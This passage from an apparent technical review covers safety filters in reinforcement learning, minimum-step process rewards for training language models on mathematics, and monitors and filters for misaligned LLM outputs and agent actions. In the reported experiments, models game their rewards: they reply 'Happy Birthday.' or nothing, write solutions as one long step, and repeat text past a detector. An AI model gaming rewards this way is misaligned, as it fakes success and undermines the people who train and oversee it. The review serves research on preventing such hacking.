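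Over five training runs per task, the simulation-based filter allowed no violations. The critic-based filter allowed some, but fewer than ordinary SAC or Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard method that limits expected total cost. On the goal task, SAC reached about the same return with either filter as without one. On the circle task, SAC learned faster and reached a higher return with the simulation-based filter, probably because it spent less time driving into the wall.

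The experiments therefore support training with a filter, but they don't test the theorem's perfect filter. The simulation-based filter is safe because its simulator is accurate and a stopped car stays safe. If a poor safety policy makes the filter too strict, the agent learns only the best policy that filter permits. Oh and colleagues also started counting violations after they had trained the filters, so the counts leave out any failures during that training.

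### A filter learned without a model

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, train a filter from recorded transitions alone, without a simulator for checking actions or equations of motion. Their filter also avoids the sudden changes of a filter that waits until danger is close and then takes over. At each moment, it picks the permitted action $u$ closest to the proposed action $u_{\text{raw}}$:

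$$\min_u \|u-u_{\text{raw}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot V(s,u) + \alpha V(s)\ge 0.$$

Here $V$ is the best achievable worst margin and $\dot V$ is its rate of change under the action. The constraint lets $V$ fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero. If the constraint always holds, $V$ after $t$ seconds is at least $e^{-\alpha t}$ times its starting value, so $V$ never becomes negative. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a value of 1 can fall to 0.61 within a second; with $\alpha = 5$, it can fall to 0.007.

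Kim and Kim assume that the system has no noise and that the action affects its motion linearly, as forces and torques usually do. The constraint is then linear in the action, and the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. One network learns $V$ and another learns its rate of change. Each network's update is a contraction if the other's estimate stays fixed, but this doesn't prove that the two converge together.

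Over a million decisions, the hopper, whose motion changes abruptly when its foot hits the ground, had no action that satisfied the learned constraint 0.23% of the time. This never happened on three simpler systems. When no action satisfies the constraint, the filter takes the action that raises the estimated safety value fastest. On the hopper and a double pendulum, PPO with the filter learned faster, earned more reward and failed much less often during training than the other methods, including PPO with a multiplier and a version of the same filter that switches suddenly.

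The filter doesn't meet the conditions of the separation theorem because it changes during training and alters safe actions that approach the boundary too quickly. A larger $\alpha$ allows more of these actions but makes the control less smooth. The filter starts out untrained, so it reduces failures during learning but doesn't eliminate them.

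## What happens when a language model is trained on its worst reasoning step?

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing out a series of steps, and a second model can score each one. If training rewards the total of these scores, the first model soon learns to raise the total without solving problems. Rewarding the lowest score instead keeps training stable for longer, because extra good steps can't make up for a bad one. But the model can still exploit flaws in the scores, and a short reply with no errors can score well even if it doesn't solve the problem.

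### Scoring each step

A common way to train a model on mathematics is to give a verifiable reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't show which step caused a wrong answer. A process reward model instead scores every step. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built one by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical language model, on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong.

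Such labels are expensive, so some researchers train the scorer from final answers alone. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a solution is wrong exactly when it contains a wrong step. The obvious prediction for the whole solution is then the highest error probability of any step, but a scorer trained this way gave useful predictions only at the last step, where its input included the entire solution. The researchers replaced the maximum with a weighted average that gives suspicious steps more weight, and the new scorer located errors better than earlier methods trained from final answers.

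Researchers had already used process reward models to choose between finished solutions, often by comparing their lowest step scores. Standard reinforcement learning, however, adds up the scores. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a nine-step solution in which the first three steps only plan the work and some later steps contain errors. The return of a step, which is the total score from that step onwards, was 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the planning steps and negative for all the others. Training on these returns makes planning more likely and solving less likely, so the model learns to describe an approach to a problem and then stop.

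### Crediting a step with the lowest score to come

The method that Cheng and colleagues propose, PURE, maximises the expected lowest score. A step's score $r_t$ plays the part of a safety margin here. If $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, the return of step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

Steps up to the worst one share the blame for it, and later steps get neither credit nor blame. The table compares this rule with the sum for a four-step solution.

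| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the solution | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Set up an equation | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Make an algebra mistake | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| State the answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The solution's step scores sum to 1.2 despite the mistake. Two more planning steps scoring 0.8 each would raise the sum to 2.8, but the minimum would still be −0.4.

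Standard training code adds rewards, so PURE changes the rewards instead of the code. It multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_t^* = \frac{e^{-r_t/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_t.$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches 0, the weight shifts entirely to the worst step, and the sum of the new rewards approaches the lowest original reward. At $T = 0.1$, the value Cheng and colleagues use, the mistake in the table gets 99.7% of the weight and the rewards add up to −0.398. At $T = 1$ they add up to 0.08, so the solution would again look good. In a test, average accuracy was 45.6% at 0.1 and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1. However, the individual scores printed for 0.1 are identical to those of a different run in the main results, so this comparison may contain an error.

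### Does sampling the text cause the recursion's error?

Adding a step to a text is a deterministic transition, because the old text and the new step determine the new text. But the model samples its steps at random, so the same beginning can lead to many solutions. A critic trained with the min/max recursion would therefore make the same error as with any other random policy.

PURE avoids this error because its main version has no critic. For each problem, the model writes eight complete solutions. The algorithm computes each solution's returns from its scores, then subtracts a baseline computed from the other seven. In one comparison, Cheng and colleagues added a critic, but it predicted the sum of the transformed rewards, so it didn't use the min/max recursion either. With the critic, the results were similar and the training passes took about 30% longer. The model also doesn't need the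 running minimum as an extra input, because its state is the full text, including every earlier step.

PURE's formula has a different flaw, however. Suppose the first step scores 0.5, and the second scores either 0.6 or 0.4. If the second scores 0.6, the first step remains the worst, so the second step's return is 0. If it scores 0.4, it is the worst step and its return is 0.4. Training therefore favours the poorer second step, although the better one gives a higher minimum. The transformed rewards have the same problem at $T = 0.1$, with a return of 0.16 for the better step and 0.29 for the poorer one.

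When the earlier scores are negative, the formula ranks the two options correctly. Rewarding each change in the running minimum would rank them correctly in both cases, because the second step would then get 0 or −0.1. The experiments don't isolate this flaw, so its practical effect is unclear.

### What the experiments found

Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They compared process rewards, verifiable rewards and a mixture in which only a tenth of the problems came with known answers. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, using the best saved version of each model.

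| Model | Before training | Process rewards | Verifiable rewards | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Process rewards did about as well as verifiable ones and reached the same accuracy on one of the tests in around 30% of the training steps. With the ordinary sum of process rewards, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, with or without the verifiable rewards. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below where it started. With the minimum instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

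The mixture's lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes mostly from one small test, AMC23, where it reached 82.5% and the other two methods each reached 60%. On the other four tests, the mixture averaged 46.0%, process rewards 45.4% and verifiable rewards 45.3%. The lead on the general Qwen2.5-7B is spread over more tests.

### The reward hacking that remained

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way its designers didn't intend. With process rewards alone, it returned at training step 270. Process rewards rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply, because the model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that no solution will follow. A reply without a bad step has a high minimum step reward, just as a robot that stands still keeps a high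 safety margin.

The way an algorithm computes its baseline can also cause hacking. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average score per step, solutions with many steps lost more than solutions with few. The model learned to write everything as one very long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps separately. Computing the baseline per token (the unit of text a model writes at a time) prevented this.

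Models can also exploit verifiable rewards. In a run that doubled the weight of the process rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five steps. Marking solutions wrong when repetition was detected didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

### Other tests of the minimum rule

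Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, reran PURE's code with two new scorers. The supervised scorer learned from the human labels in PRM800K, and the unsupervised one learned from the probabilities that a language model assigned to each step being correct. With the supervised scorer, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in under 50 steps, and adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent rapid reward hacking. With the unsupervised scorer, training finished without signs of hacking on both mathematical models. Both scorers eventually led to hacking on Qwen2.5-7B. The minimum rule alone therefore doesn't make training stable, and the quality of the scores matters at least as much.

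Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger support in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*. They trained models on multiple-choice medical questions without using the correct answers. The reward for a whole solution was its lowest step score, and every step shared that reward, which avoids the flaw in PURE's formula. The average accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 63.5% to 74.0%, compared with 67.1% when the reward was for agreeing with the model's most common answer. When they used the mean step score instead of the minimum, the reward approached its limit while accuracy fell. Even with the minimum, they had to give zero reward to solutions without a readable answer, because the step scores alone could favour solutions that never reach one.

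The main objection to the minimum, raised in *VeriGate* (2026), is that it relies on a single score, which may be wrong. *VeriGate* adds up future scores instead, so that later steps provide further evidence about an earlier one. If a scorer wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently, it rejects at least one step in 64% of correct twenty-step solutions, and the minimum would penalise all of these. The minimum also penalises a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it, unless the scorer allows for corrections.

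The minimum step score has no clear advantage for choosing between finished solutions. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports slightly better results with the mean step score, but keeps the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. This is compatible with the training results, because a model cannot adapt to a scoring rule that is applied only after it has written its solutions.

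### From solving problems to acting

An agent built on a language model also calls tools, reads web pages and exchanges messages with people. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the agent's next state then depends on more than its own text. The same search can return different results tomorrow, a payment can fail, and a person can misunderstand a request. The agent also sees only part of the situation, such as a web page but not the database behind it. Always choosing the most likely next word would remove the randomness in the agent's own text, but not in how tools and people respond.

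Whole-run returns still handle this randomness correctly, but they need many runs, and researchers often can't restore a website to an earlier state to try a different action. Process rewards can also distract an agent from its task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that earned process rewards for behaviour such as inspecting and reflecting on its work. After 30 training updates, these rewards kept rising while the results got worse, possibly because the agent used up its allowed interactions. Phasing out the process rewards between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem.

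*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) applies the minimum to agents that manage a memory, crediting each memory operation with the lowest score from that operation onward. Raising the score of an operation that isn't the lowest adds no credit, whereas with a sum it always would. But an agent can still make its worst operation look better to the scorer without improving it.

### The safety Bellman equation for language models

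In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) use the safety Bellman equation to predict whether a model is about to write something offensive. The margin is 0.5 minus a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text so far is offensive. They assume that the model always picks the most likely next token, which makes the continuation deterministic and the equation exact apart from its discount. Most chatbots sample their tokens instead, so a prompt that this method correctly rates as safe under that assumption can still lead to an offensive reply.

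On one model, Llama2-7b, the monitor flagged 98% of unsafe replies and passed 75% of safe ones. If one reply in ten were unsafe, it would raise about 98 correct alarms and 225 false ones per 1,000 replies. A simpler version, trained only on whether the finished reply was offensive, flagged 96% and passed 84%, but usually warned later. The monitor can also change the model's internal state to steer it away from unsafe replies. Across five models, this made 54% to 85% of previously unsafe replies safe, but usually made the replies less coherent.

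*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) accounts for sampling by building a tree of likely continuations, labelling each ending as harmful or harmless, and averaging the labels backwards through the tree. Because the labels are yes or no, the average is the exact probability of harm within the tree, as with yes-or-no costs.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) train ReGuard, a safety filter for AI agents. ReGuard is a small language model trained by Q-learning on simulated outcomes, and it can replace a dangerous action with a safer one. Each token counts as an action, but the discount applies only when a reply ends, so a long reply doesn't shorten the filter's horizon.

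In a driving task with deterministic motion, the agent read a description of the road and steered left, right or straight ahead. ReGuard's own policy reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85% for a controller that could see the exact positions. But ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, accepting 44% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed.

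A shopping task required the agent to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, while the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded from five. In a real shop, prices could change at random before checkout, and the recursion could understate that risk, as with the delivery robot on the wet floor.

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to advise a simulated driver, played by another language model, when ReGuard predicted danger. The driver's failure rate fell from 55% to 25%. For a driver that responded only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell from 68% to 57%. The researchers gave ReGuard the safe steering action, so the test mainly measured whether it could choose when to give advice and persuade the driver to follow it.
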